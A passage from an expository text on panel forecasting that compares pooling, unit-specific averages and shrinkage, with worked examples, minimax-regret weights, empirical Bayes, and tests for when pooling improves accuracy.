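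To choose the set, Nibbering and Paap leave out one observation of the unit of interest at a time, predict it from the remaining data, and keep the set with the smallest squared errors. With 10 units there are 512 possible sets for each forecast, and a computer can check them all. With 50 units there are more than 500 trillion, so in large panels Nibbering and Paap rank the other units by how well each one's parameters fit the unit of interest and add them in that order.

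A test of the method used six predictors and annual data from 1963 to 2003 to forecast the market leverage of 172 US firms, which is the ratio of a firm's debt to the market value of its assets. Each firm's data were rescaled to have mean zero and variance one, so firms shared slopes but not levels. Over the last 15 years of data, the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) was 7.5 percent lower with the asymmetric groups than with separate regressions. It was 5.5 percent higher than with separate regressions when the clusters were symmetric, and 20 percent higher with full pooling. Over the last ten and the last five years, the asymmetric groups still had an MSFE 5 to 6 percent lower than separate regressions.

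The chosen groups were mostly small. Half of the 1989 forecasts used seven firms or fewer, though one used 153. The groups also changed a lot over time, which may mean that the firms changed or that the search was partly fitting noise. When units are identical, searching for groups is less accurate than pooling them all. In simulations with 10 identical units, the search's error beyond noise was 40 percent as large as that of separate regressions, compared with 8 percent for full pooling. Nibbering and Paap didn't include shrinkage forecasts in the leverage test, so it remains open whether choosing a group for each firm would beat shrinking all firms' estimates towards a common centre.

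## Accuracy on average and accuracy for a particular unit

Shrinkage can lower the average error across 300 cities, but it raises the error for cities with very unusual means because it pulls their forecasts towards a value that is wrong for them. This is a serious problem for a forecaster who must judge a single city, though it matters little to one responsible for the whole panel.

### What shrinkage does to typical and unusual units

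Take a unit with a given true mean $\mu_i$, and put weight $w$ on its own average and the rest on the common mean $m$. The MSFE of this forecast is

$$\sigma_i^2 + (1-w)^2(\mu_i-m)^2 + w^2\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{T}.$$

The middle term is the squared bias, which grows without limit as the unit's mean moves away from $m$. In the panel of 300 cities, the noise variance is 9, the common mean is 3 percent, the true means have a variance of 1, and the best common weight after five years is 0.36. The table gives the MSFE for cities with different true means.

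| City's true mean | Own average | Common mean | Shrinkage forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.80 | 9.00 | 9.23 |
| 4 | 10.80 | 10.00 | 9.64 |
| 5 | 10.80 | 13.00 | 10.88 |
| 6 | 10.80 | 18.00 | 12.95 |

With the best common weight, shrinkage beats a unit's own average when

$$(\mu_i-m)^2 < 2\tau^2+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{T}.$$

A city gains from shrinkage if its true mean is within 1.95 points of the common mean. If the means follow a normal distribution, about 95 percent of the 300 cities gain and about 15 lose. The share that loses rises towards 16 percent as the cities' histories get longer, although by then shrinkage barely changes any forecast.

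The table sorts cities by their true means, but a forecaster sees only their five-year averages. Sorting by those averages reverses which forecast is more accurate for cities at 6. If the true means are normally distributed, cities with an average of 6 have true means that centre on 4.1, because most of their averages are above their true means by chance. For these cities, the expected squared error beyond noise is 4.36 with the own average and 0.64 with shrinkage. For cities whose true mean is 6, it is 1.80 with the own average and 3.95 with shrinkage.

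The two ways of sorting correspond to fixed and random means, which Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, call "Model-I" and "Model-II". If every mean comes from the same known distribution, shrinkage lowers the expected error for every unit, since no unit is an outlier before its mean is drawn. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a city's data look unusual because its mean is unusual or because of chance.

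### A separate weight for each unit

Giacomini and colleagues argue that the usual shrinkage methods minimize aggregate loss, the average over all units, even when a decision concerns one person or firm and so depends on individual loss. Their model gives each unit's mean its own variance $\lambda_i^2$ around the common mean, as well as its own noise variance. The best weight on the unit's own average is then

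$$w_i = \frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i^2+\sigma_i^2/T}.$$

They call this the oracle weight because a forecaster would have to know both variances to use it. It has the same form as the best weight derived earlier, with $\lambda_i^2$ in place of the common $\tau^2$.

Suppose two cities both averaged 6 percent growth over five years. One is a mining town, where long-run growth could plausibly be far from 3 percent, so $\lambda_i^2$ is 9. The other is a suburb with $\lambda_i^2=0.25$. The oracle weights are 0.83 for the mining town and 0.12 for the suburb, which give forecasts of 5.5 and 3.4 percent. A common weight of 0.36 gives 4.1 percent for both.

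James–Stein shrinkage estimates that common weight from the spread of all the averages. If 290 of the 300 cities are ordinary, they largely determine how far the estimates for the other ten move towards the common mean. Giacomini and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the majority". The resulting error for a unit is the gap between the common weight and the oracle weight, multiplied by the distance between the unit's average and the common mean, so it is largest for units with extreme averages.

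They also object to exchangeability, which empirical Bayes methods usually assume. Units are exchangeable if shuffling their labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Their means may differ, but before seeing the outcomes, the forecaster must have no reason to expect one unit to differ from another in any particular way. Standard methods impose this by treating every unit's mean and noise variance as draws from a common distribution. The assumption fails if a city's name shows that it is a mining town and mining towns have a different distribution of means. The forecast for a suburb then depends on how many mining towns are in the panel.

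Units can still be exchangeable when their values of $\lambda_i^2$ differ. If the forecaster cannot tell which cities have large variances, the variances can be treated as random draws too. The means then come from a single heavy-tailed distribution, which a flexible empirical Bayes method can estimate. Using individual variances improves on this method only if the forecaster knows something about the particular unit.

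The unit's history contains little information about $\lambda_i^2$, the variance of the distribution that its mean $\mu_i$ came from. Each unit has only one mean, so even with an endless history that revealed $\mu_i$, the forecaster could estimate $\lambda_i^2$ only by the single squared deviation $(\mu_i-m)^2$. If the means are normally distributed, the standard error of that estimate is 141 percent of the true value.

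### Minimax regret

Since the forecaster cannot learn $\lambda_i^2$ precisely, Giacomini and colleagues use the minimax regret criterion to look for a forecast that does reasonably well whatever the value of $\lambda_i^2$. A forecast's regret is its MSFE minus the MSFE of the best available forecast in the same circumstances. The forecaster finds each forecast's largest regret over all the circumstances considered possible, then chooses the forecast whose largest regret is smallest.

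Suppose a city has five years of data, a noise variance of 9, and a $\lambda_i^2$ of either 0 or 9. The table compares three forecasts, leaving out next year's noise.

| Forecast | Error if $\lambda_i^2=0$ | Error if $\lambda_i^2=9$ | Regret if $\lambda_i^2=0$ | Regret if $\lambda_i^2=9$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own average | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Common mean | 0 | 9.00 | 0 | 7.20 | 7.20 |
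| Equal mixture | 0.45 | 2.70 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Minimax regret selects the equal mixture. The older minimax criterion, which uses the largest error instead of the largest regret, would select the own average because 1.80 is less than 2.70. It does not account for the large gain from pooling when the cities are alike. A weakness of minimax regret is that its selection depends on which forecasts are compared. Adding a fourth forecast can change which of the original three ranks best, even if the fourth is not selected.

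Giacomini and colleagues prove a theorem about minimax regret in a simplified, split-sample setting. The forecaster knows $m$, uses the unit's latest outcome as the unit-specific forecast, and calculates the weight $W_i$ on it from earlier outcomes only. The weight is therefore independent of the noise in the latest outcome. The theorem assumes that the unit's mean and all its shocks are independent, that $W_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and that

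$$\text{Cov}\big[(\mu_i-m)^2,\,(1-W_i)^2\big]\le 0.$$

This covariance condition rules out weights that tend to shrink a unit more when its mean is further from the centre. Under these assumptions, the MSFE is $2\sigma_i^2$ for the latest outcome, $\sigma_i^2+\lambda_i^2$ for the common mean, and

$$\sigma_i^2+\sigma_i^2E[W_i^2]+E\big[(\mu_i-m)^2(1-W_i)^2\big]$$

for the mixture. By the covariance condition, the last term is at most $\lambda_i^2E[(1-W_i)^2]$. Since $W_i^2+(1-W_i)^2$ never exceeds 1, the mixture's error beyond noise is at most the larger of $\sigma_i^2$ and $\lambda_i^2$. The mixture is therefore never worse than the worse of the two simple forecasts.

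The theorem applies to ratios $\lambda_i^2/\sigma_i^2$ from $1-\nu$ to $1+\nu$, for some $\nu$ below 1. Over that range, the mixture's largest regret is no greater than that of either simple forecast. It is smaller if the weight sometimes lies strictly between 0 and 1, or if the covariance is negative. When $\lambda_i^2=\sigma_i^2$, the two simple forecasts are equally accurate, and the mixture's MSFE is no higher than theirs.

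This is a good argument for mixing but a weaker one for individual weights. Any constant weight between 0 and 1 has a covariance of zero and satisfies the condition, so the theorem also supports a James–Stein weight. Individual weights can add to the gain by shrinking units with unusual means less, which makes the covariance negative. In simulations by Giacomini and colleagues, the covariance fell from −0.134 to −0.254 as the tails of the distribution of means became heavier.

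### Estimating a weight from a handful of observations

A few outcomes can provide an estimate of a unit's weight because differences between successive outcomes come only from noise (the unit's mean cancels), while distances from the common mean also reflect the unit's own deviation. Giacomini and colleagues use this contrast in two of their three types of weight. They use the whole history for both the weight and the forecast because splitting a short history wastes data.

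The city from the opening example had growth of 9, 2, 7, 4 and 8 percent, and the common mean is 3. Its squared deviations from 3 average 15.8, which estimates $\lambda_i^2+\sigma_i^2$. The four squared differences between successive years sum to 99, and each has an expected value of $2\sigma_i^2$, so the estimated noise variance is $99/8$, or about 12.4. Subtracting this from 15.8 leaves an estimate of 3.4 for $\lambda_i^2$. The estimated oracle weight is $3.4/(3.4+12.4/5)=0.58$, which gives a forecast of 4.7 percent. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the forecaster sets the weight to zero.

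The second weight comes from minimax regret. Let $s$ be the ratio of the unit's squared deviation from the common mean to the squared noise in its average, both in expectation given the data. In units of the latter, the regret of a weight $W$ is

$$W^2+s(1-W)^2-\frac{s}{s+1}.$$

This is a convex function of $s$, so it is largest at one end of the range of possible values. At $s=0$ the regret is $W^2$. Making the regrets at the two ends equal gives

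$$W = 1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde s+1}},$$

where $\tilde s$ is the upper end of the range. To estimate $\tilde s$, Giacomini and colleagues divide the unit's largest squared deviation from $m$ by its estimated noise variance over $T$. For the city this is $36/2.475=14.5$, so the weight is 0.75 and the forecast is 5.2 percent. They describe the estimate of the upper end as a heuristic. The derivation also ignores any relation, given the data, between the unit's true deviation and the noise in its average. They concede that this may fail for an outlier with a noisy history, which is the kind of unit that most needs a good weight.

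The third type weights each forecast by the inverse of the sum of its past squared errors. For the city's past outcomes, the squared errors sum to 34 around its own average and 79 around the common mean. The city's own average therefore gets a weight of $79/(34+79)=0.70$, and the forecast is 5.1 percent. Another version uses the errors from forecasting later outcomes with earlier ones, and neither version assumes that the model is correct.

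All of these weights are noisy. If the city's five growth rates had come in rising order, the estimated oracle weight would be 0.97 instead of 0.58, and the minimax-regret weight would be 0.90 instead of 0.75, even though the order contains no information when noise is independent over time. Giacomini and colleagues found that the minimax-regret weight performed similarly when they used the usual sample variance, which doesn't depend on the order.

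The two better-performing weights also have lower limits. The weight based on errors within the history is always at least one half, because no constant fits a history better than its own average. The minimax-regret weight, computed from successive differences, is always at least $1-1/\sqrt{1+T/2}$, or 0.47 with five periods, because no successive difference can exceed twice the largest deviation from $m$. In the panel of 300 cities, both methods would therefore give every city's own average more weight than 0.36, the weight that is best on average. If all cities had the same mean, the right weight would be zero, but the lower limit of the minimax-regret weight would rise towards 1 as histories lengthened.

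In simulations with two past observations, normal data and a noise variance of 1, the minimax-regret weight did best over most values of $\lambda_i^2$ from 0 to 2. The weight based on errors within the history was slightly worse throughout. The estimated oracle weight and the weight based on errors on later outcomes were better only when $\lambda_i^2$ was very small.

A second set of simulations compared the minimax-regret weight with James–Stein shrinkage, again with two past observations and a noise variance of 1. All unit means came from one distribution, an assumption of James–Stein shrinkage. The differences in squared forecast error, averaged over 10,000 draws, were as follows.

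| Distribution of means | Variance of means | Individual weights minus James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | +0.019 |
| Normal | 3 | +0.025 |
| Laplace | 2 | −0.005 |
| Double Pareto (heaviest tails) | 1.1 | −0.027 |

These differences are at most about 2 percent of the MSFE on average, but they are larger for particular units. With heavy tails, individual weights did much better for units far from the centre. They also did better for units near the centre when the means were widely spread, because they put less weight on a unit's own average when it stays close to the common mean. James–Stein did better for units in between. These designs did not include an empirical Bayes forecast with a flexible prior, which would also adapt to heavy tails.

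### The reply from empirical Bayes

Much of the harm that linear shrinkage does to outliers comes from using the same weight at every distance from the centre, which is right only if the means are normally distributed. Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, simulated 1,000 units whose means followed a skewed, lognormal distribution. Linear shrinkage moved the forecasts in both tails too far. A prior of unrestricted shape, estimated from the same data, gave forecasts close to the ideal ones except in the far right tail, where there were few units. They also fit a version of this model to workers' earnings. It draws each worker's mean and noise variance from a joint distribution of any shape, so it does not assume that the two are unrelated.

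Liu and colleagues measured the effect on outlying units by simulating 1,000 units over four periods, with a skewed distribution of unit levels whose variance equalled that of the noise. The table shows how much each forecast's error exceeds that of their oracle forecaster, as a fraction of the oracle's uncertainty about the levels. The top 5 percent are the units whose latest outcomes were highest.

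| Forecast | All units | Top 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Normal distribution of levels | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Flexible mixture of normals | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Kernel density estimate, too little smoothing | 0.09 | 1.34 |

Shrinkage that assumed a normal distribution improved average accuracy but made forecasts for the top group worse than no shrinkage did. The flexible mixture improved accuracy both on average and for the top group. A poorly tuned flexible method also did well on average, but for the top group it was nearly three times as bad as no shrinkage. Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasting "winners" and "losers" remains difficult.

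Koenker and Gu explain that when a forecaster applies one rule to every unit's own data, the average error equals the expected error for a unit picked at random from the panel. This holds even if the means are fixed numbers rather than random draws. If the forecaster knew the shape of the noise and the distribution of means and noise variances across the panel, the Bayesian posterior mean would have the lowest average error of any such rule. Individual weights are also such a rule, so they can have a lower average error than empirical Bayes only when empirical Bayes uses a wrong or poorly estimated distribution.

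The distribution of the noise matters as much as that of the means. An extreme average may come from an unusual unit or from an unusual shock. Heavy-tailed noise makes the second explanation more likely, so the forecast should shrink outliers more. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, simulated 500 units in which a fifth of the shocks had three times the usual standard deviation. Nine tenths of the units had a mean of 0 and the rest had a mean of 3. Using a flexible prior and assuming normal noise gave a mean squared error of 0.96, while allowing for heavier tails in the noise reduced it to 0.66. When the noise was normal, allowing for heavier tails raised the error from 0.35 to 0.42.

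Giacomini and colleagues criticize empirical Bayes for depending on the noise distribution, and these results support that criticism. Their own weights don't require an assumption about the distribution's shape, but they can still be too high when a one-time shock makes a unit look unusual. A city with growth of exactly 3 percent for four years and 13 percent in the fifth would get a minimax-regret weight of 0.84 on its own average, even though its growth was unusual in only one year.

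A forecaster can also limit the harm to outliers without estimating a weight for each unit. In 1971, Efron and Morris proposed rules that shrink as usual near the centre but never move a forecast more than a fixed distance from the unit's own average. With a limit of one point, the city that averaged 6 percent gets a forecast of 5 instead of 4.1. For a city whose true mean is 6, the expected error beyond noise falls from 3.95 to 2.40, and it cannot exceed 2.80 for any city. If the means are normal, the average error beyond noise rises from 0.64 to 0.85, which keeps 82 percent of the gain over own averages. In 1972, Efron and Morris extended the idea to James–Stein shrinkage and found that limiting the risk to individual units gives up only a small part of the total gain.

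Koenker and Gu compute rules that minimize the average error while limiting the expected error for any true mean. In simulations with 1,000 units and normally distributed means that varied as much as the noise, ordinary shrinkage had 50 percent of the error of the units' own averages. A rule that guarded against 5 percent of the means lying anywhere had 53 percent, and one that guarded against 40 percent had 68 percent. Some protection therefore adds little to the average error, and for a forecaster who worries about outliers it seems a better starting point than weights estimated from five observations.

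### Matching the goal to the decision

A chain that divides next week's stock among its shops bears the cost of every shop's forecast error, so a low average error across shops is a sensible goal, and shrinkage suits it. If the chain only needs a budget for total sales, the choice of forecast hardly matters. When the shops have equally long histories and shrinkage uses the same weight for all of them, the shops' own averages, the pooled forecasts and the shrinkage forecasts all add up to the same total.

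A school district deciding whether to dismiss a teacher should not necessarily rely on that teacher's own average. Suppose teachers' true effects and yearly scores vary as the cities' growth rates do, and the district sets a minimum of 1 for the true effect. If the true effects are normally distributed around 3, a teacher who averages 0 over five years has only about a 12 percent probability of a true effect below 1. Shrinkage protects teachers who were unlucky, but it also means keeping some whose true effects are below the minimum. If the district knows something relevant about the teacher, such as a recent move to a much harder school, the units are no longer exchangeable, and the district should shrink towards the average of comparable teachers.

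Some decisions select units by their records, as when a health system rewards the hospitals with the best results. Liu and colleagues point out that selecting units on observed data does not change the optimal forecast, so with the right prior the posterior mean remains best for the selected group. A prior that fits most hospitals but not those in the tail would be most harmful here, because every reward depends on forecasts in the tail.

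Empirical Bayes needs many parallel problems to be effective, as the statistician Bradley Efron wrote in 2019. A bank that forecasts revenue for eight branches cannot estimate the shape of a distribution from eight means. It can still use individual weights, which need only the common mean from the other branches, or a simple weighted average with a limit on how far any forecast can move.

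## Judging from the data whether pooling will help

The pooling rule depends on how far apart the units' true means are, but a forecaster sees only their sample averages, which noise spreads further apart. A forecaster who used the spread of the averages as the spread of the means would find differences even among identical units, and would pool too rarely.

### Estimating the spread of the true means

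Let $B$ be the variance of the $N$ unit averages:

$$B = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^N(\bar y_i-\bar y)^2, \qquad E[B] = S^2+\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{T}.$$

The second term in the expectation is the estimation variance of a unit's own average. To subtract it, the forecaster needs the noise variance, which can be estimated from how much each unit's outcomes vary around their own average:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N(T-1)}\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{t=1}^T(y_{it}-\bar y_i)^2, \qquad \hat S^2 = B-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{T}.$$

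In the means-only model, $\hat S^2$ equals $S^2$ on average, even if the noise is not normal and some units are noisier than others. It can be negative when the units are similar, in which case it is natural to conclude that the data show no spread.

Pooling has the lower average error when $S^2<\bar\sigma^2/T$. Replacing both sides with their estimates gives

$$B < \frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{T}.$$

The 2 appears because noise contributes $\bar\sigma^2/T$ to the variance of the averages, and at break-even the true means contribute the same amount again.

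### An F ratio of two

Analysis of variance, the standard method for comparing group means, uses the ratio

$$F = \frac{B}{\hat\sigma^2/T}.$$

When all means are equal, $F$ is about 1. When pooled and unit-specific forecasts are equally accurate, it is about 2. A forecaster who must choose between them should therefore pool when $F$ is below 2. This threshold is a derivation from the formulas above, not a rule taken from the forecasting papers. The same algebra gives an estimate of the average gain from pooling:

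$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{T}\,(2-F).$$

In the panel of 300 cities, the five-year averages have a variance of 2.8 and the noise variance is 9, so $F=2.8/(9/5)=1.56$. The estimated gain from pooling is 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.26 if the noise is normal.

The usual F test checks whether the averages differ by more than noise alone would produce, which is different from whether pooling will improve forecasts. The table compares the test's 5 percent critical value, above which it rejects equal means, with the forecasting threshold. The last column shows how much $F$ varies from sample to sample at break-even, assuming normal noise and normally distributed means.

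| Panel | Critical value for equal means | Forecasting threshold | Standard deviation of F at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units, 5 periods | 2.87 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 100 units, 10 periods | 1.26 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 300 units, 5 periods | 1.16 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 units, 10 periods | 1.08 | 2 | 0.09 |

With 100 units and 10 periods, the test rejects equal means for any $F$ between 1.26 and 2, even though pooling probably forecasts better. If the true $S^2$ is half its break-even value, pooling cuts the error beyond noise almost in half, yet the test rejects equal means about 86 percent of the time. The cities also fall in this range, since their $F$ of 1.56 is above their critical value of 1.16 but below 2. Adding units widens this range, because the critical value falls towards 1 while the forecasting threshold stays at 2.

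In a panel of five units the conflict is reversed. An $F$ of 2.5 doesn't reject equal means, but it favours the units' own averages. This evidence is weak because $F$ varies so much in a panel this small.

Both thresholds assume independent noise. If every pair of units has noise correlation $\rho$, the shared part of the noise adds nothing to $B$ but still adds to $\hat\sigma^2$. The break-even value of $F$ is then about $2(1-\rho)$, or 1 when $\rho = 0.5$. Subtracting each period's average across units before estimating the noise variance, and using the divisor $(N-1)(T-1)$, restores the threshold of 2.

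Noise that persists over time has the opposite effect, because it makes a unit's average less precise than $\hat\sigma^2/T$ implies. If 30 percent of each period's noise carries over to the next, units with identical means have an $F$ of about 1.86 in long histories. If 50 percent carries over, $F$ is about 3, and a forecaster following the rule would not pool the units even though their means are identical.

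### The forecast poolability test

With predictors, differences in slopes matter only so far as they change the forecasts. In their 2022 working paper, Pesaran and colleagues therefore test the forecasts instead of the coefficients. For each unit they take the gap between the forecast from its own coefficients $\hat\theta_i$ and the forecast from the average coefficients $\bar\theta$, and compare the squared gap with twice the estimation variance:

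$$\omega_i^2 = \frac{\big[w_{i,T+1}'(\hat\theta_i-\bar\theta)\big]^2}{2\,\sigma_i^2\,w_{i,T+1}'Q_i^{-1}w_{i,T+1}/T}, \qquad PF = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\omega_i^2-1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The null hypothesis is that the two forecasts have equal expected error for every unit. If it holds, each $\omega_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2, so $PF$ follows a standard normal distribution in a large panel. The test is one-sided, and a large value of $PF$ favours unit-specific forecasts.

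With a constant as the only predictor and a known, common noise variance, the statistic is approximately

$$PF \approx \sqrt{\frac N2}\left(\frac F2-1\right),$$

so it is zero when $F$ is 2. The test and the F rule share the same break-even point but not the same decision. At the 5 percent level and with 100 units, the test abandons pooling only when $F$ exceeds about 2.5. That gives pooling the benefit of the doubt, and someone who simply wants the smaller expected error has no reason to do so.

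The assumptions are strict. The noise must be normal and independent over time and across units. The coefficients must be independent draws from a normal distribution, unrelated to the predictors. The predictors must be strictly exogenous, so they cannot include past outcomes.

Each unit's noise variance is also hard to estimate well from a short history. Pesaran and colleagues estimate it by summing the unit's squared errors around the forecasts from the average coefficients and dividing by a number that is correct only under the null hypothesis. In the means-only model the divisor is $T+1$, since at break-even the unit's deviation from the common mean adds one extra $\sigma_i^2$ to the sum. They justify this version of the test only when both $N$ and $T$ are relatively large.

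Pesaran and colleagues' application to monthly stock returns suggests that shared shocks matter here too. The median statistic was −19.85, which strongly favours pooling. But with independent noise and identical coefficients, the expected value is about $-\sqrt{N/8}$, or −18.5 for their largest estimation panel, which had 2,726 stocks. A median below that is probably due to market-wide movements, which reduce the spread of the estimated coefficients. Pooling may well be right for stock returns, but the size of the statistic exaggerates the evidence for it. The outline of the paper's 2026 version no longer includes the test.

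### A confidence interval for the difference in error

Kutta and colleagues estimate how much the two errors differ and attach a confidence interval to the answer. They treat the slopes as fixed numbers and choose the next period's predictors in advance, so the interval applies to one specified scenario. Averaged over units, the unit-specific error minus the pooled error is exactly

$$E^{\text{ind}}-E^{\text{pool}} = E_1-E_2-E_3.$$

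Here $E_1$ is the estimation variance of the unit-specific forecasts, $E_2$ is the squared bias from pooling, and $E_3$ is the estimation variance of the pooled forecasts. In a large panel $E_3$ is negligible, so the decision depends on whether $E_2$ is smaller than $E_1$.

The obvious estimate of $E_2$ puts the estimated slopes in place of the true ones. Call it $\hat E$. Estimated slopes differ partly because of noise, so $\hat E$ is close to $E_1+E_2$. Subtracting an estimate of $E_1$ once leaves the squared bias, and subtracting it a second time compares that bias with the estimation variance:

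$$\hat E-2\hat E_1 \approx E_2-E_1 \approx E^{\text{pool}}-E^{\text{ind}}.$$

A negative value favours pooling. If the only predictor is a constant, this test is the F rule with a threshold of $2N/(N-1)$ instead of 2, because the estimate leaves out $E_3$.

The theory covers close cases, in which the slopes differ by no more than a constant divided by $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of periods. Kutta and colleagues call this moderate heterogeneity. A few units may differ by more, as long as their number is small compared with $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the total number of units. $N$ can grow faster than $T$, but more slowly than $T^2$.

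Under these conditions the estimate is approximately normal, and a two-sided 95 percent interval is

$$\hat E-2\hat E_1 \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{\hat s}{T\sqrt N},$$

where $\hat s$ is an estimated standard deviation that can allow for dependence over time and across units. The formula printed in the December 2025 paper uses the normal quantiles at $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$ the multiplier would be 1.64 and the interval would cover the true difference only 90 percent of the time. In the simulations, though, the interval with known variances covers it about 95 percent of the time, so Kutta and colleagues probably used 1.96 there.

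For the 300 cities, assuming independent normal noise, the estimate is −0.81 and the interval runs from about −1.4 to −0.2. The whole interval is below zero, which supports pooling, although five years is a much shorter history than the theory is meant for.

### How well the interval works

Kutta and colleagues tested the interval with five predictors and 5,000 simulated panels per design. In the designs with unequal slopes, all five slopes were 1 for half the units and 2 for the other half. The table shows how often a nominal 95 percent interval contained the true difference.

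| Design | N=100, T=20 | N=500, T=10 | N=500, T=20 | N=500, T=40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slopes, independent noise | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Unequal slopes, independent noise | 96.6% | 97.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Equal slopes, serial correlation 0.3 | 99.1% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 97.8% |
| Unequal slopes, serial correlation 0.3 | 95.1% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| Unequal slopes, serial correlation 0.5 | 92.5% | 86.3% | 85.1% | 92.2% |
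| Equal slopes, separate unit intercepts | 99.1% | 35.5% | 94.2% | 99.4% |

When slopes are equal and noise is independent, the interval is too wide because the formula for $\hat s$ uses the estimated slopes, which differ even when the true slopes are equal. In the means-only model, this triples the estimated variance and makes the interval $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ times as long as it should be. The simulated intervals were mostly about 1.75 times as long as those with known variances. The extra width does little harm because the whole interval still tends to lie below zero, which leads to the right choice.

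The low coverage rates are more serious. Serial correlation and subtracting each unit's average to remove its intercept both bias the estimate of $E_1$. Longer histories reduce the bias. Adding units does not, but it still narrows the interval, so a large panel with short histories can give a precise but wrong estimate, as in the 35.5 percent case. A method that also allows for noise variances that change with the predictors needs even longer histories. With equal slopes, 500 units and 40 periods, its coverage was 0.3 percent.

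In each of these designs, either the pooled or the unit-specific forecast is clearly more accurate. With slopes of 1 and 2 on all five predictors, pooling adds roughly 7.5 to the squared error if next period's predictors resemble past ones, compared with a noise variance of only 1. With equal slopes, pooling is better. The simulations therefore don't show how the interval performs when the two forecasts are about equally accurate, which is when a forecaster would most want it. The appendix also has a table for randomly drawn slopes, but its figures are identical to those for another design, so one of the two sets was probably copied by mistake.

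Kutta and colleagues object to the 2022 poolability test for three reasons. It assumes independent normal noise. Its theory keeps $T$ fixed, but the forecaster needs a large $T$ to estimate the noise variances, which the test treats as known. Because its slopes are random, the null hypothesis of exactly equal errors is itself a random event with probability zero under standard assumptions, so it is hard to say what a 5 percent error rate means.

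The last objection matters for the stated significance level, but less for a forecaster who only wants to know whether the panel is above or below break-even. The interval also has a limitation, because it allows past noise to be serially correlated but assumes that next period's noise is independent of the past. If shocks persist, a unit's latest errors help predict its next outcome, but neither forecast in the comparison uses them.

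### Holding back the latest periods

A forecaster can also avoid most of these assumptions by holding back the last few periods, forecasting them from earlier data, and comparing the errors. Pick and Timmermann note that the ranking of methods can depend on whether the forecaster compares the average error or the largest error for any unit.

To judge whether a difference in average error could be chance, they adapt a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995 for single time series. Let $\Delta L_{it}$ be the squared error of one forecast minus that of the other, over $H$ held-back periods. The panel version is

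$$PDM = \frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt{NH}}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\Delta L_{it}}{\hat\sigma_{\Delta}},$$

where $\hat\sigma_\Delta$ estimates the standard deviation of the numerator. Under equal accuracy, the ratio is approximately standard normal. One way to get $\hat\sigma_\Delta$ is to add up the differences across units within each period and then measure how these totals vary over time. This allows any pattern of correlation between units in the same period, but it leaves only $H$ numbers to work with, however many units there are.

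A shock that raises growth by the same amount in every city does not affect the comparison between the cities' own averages and the pooled average, because both sets of forecasts have the same mean. But a boom that mainly lifts cities with high past growth makes their own averages look like better forecasts than they would in a normal year.

Pick and Timmermann also describe a test for groups of units, such as large and small cities. The null hypothesis is that pooled and unit-specific forecasts are equally accurate within every group, but the statistic averages the differences in accuracy across groups. If pooling helps small cities and hurts large ones by similar amounts, these differences can cancel and the test may detect neither effect.

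Holdout comparisons need a lot of data, which short panels lack. For the 300 cities, the gain of 0.80 would be estimated with a standard error of about 0.6 from one extra year of outcomes, and matching the precision of the estimate based on $F$ would take around five such years. Holding back data also shortens the history used for the forecasts, which favours pooling. Suppose the five shops have eight weeks of data and the analyst holds back two. Pooling has the lower expected error with six weeks of data (4.63 against 4.67), but the shops' own averages have the lower expected error with all eight (4.50 against 4.60).

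A holdout makes most sense when histories are long or when the analyst suspects that unit means drift. The F ratio makes better use of a short history, provided the noise is close to independent over time.

### What choosing costs compared with shrinking

Using a test or threshold to pick one forecast is called pretesting. The F ratio also gives the shrinkage weight. In a large panel with equal noise, the best weight on a unit's own average is approximately

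$$1-\frac1F.$$

The shrinkage weight is one half when $F$ is 2, so choosing by the F rule is the same as rounding the weight to 0 or 1, which discards information the forecaster already has.

The cost is easy to work out for a pretest that always picks the better of the two forecasts. Let $r$ be $S^2$ divided by $\bar\sigma^2/T$. In a large panel the pretest's error beyond noise is $\min(1,r)\,\bar\sigma^2/T$ and that of the best mixture is $\frac{r}{1+r}\,\bar\sigma^2/T$, so the pretest's error is larger by a fraction

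$$\min\left(r,\frac1r\right).$$

When $S^2$ is at its break-even value, the better of the pooled and unit-specific forecasts has twice as much error beyond noise as shrinkage. Its error is 50 percent larger than that of shrinkage when $S^2$ is half or double the break-even value, and 10 percent larger when $S^2$ is a tenth or ten times that value. For the cities, the error beyond noise is 1.0 with pooling and 0.64 with shrinkage.

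In small panels the pretest also makes mistakes. For the five shops, with normal noise of known variance, pooling only when $F$ is below 2 gives an average MSFE of 5.09 with three weeks of data, 4.81 with five and 4.50 with ten. James–Stein shrinkage gives 4.99, 4.64 and 4.35. At five weeks the pretest is slightly worse than always using the shops' own averages, and clearly worse than always pooling. It switches to the shops' own averages mostly when noise has spread them apart, which is when they are least accurate.

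Pesaran and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated their poolability test with 500 units and 20 periods. They report the median across units of each method's MSFE relative to unit-specific forecasts. In one design, where predictors explained about 60 percent of the variation and parameters differed moderately, this ratio was 1.14 for pooling and 1.00 for the pretest, which correctly chose unit-specific forecasts. Combining the pooled and unit-specific forecasts gave a ratio of 0.94. The pretest chose well even though the design included past outcomes as predictors, which the theory of the test excludes.

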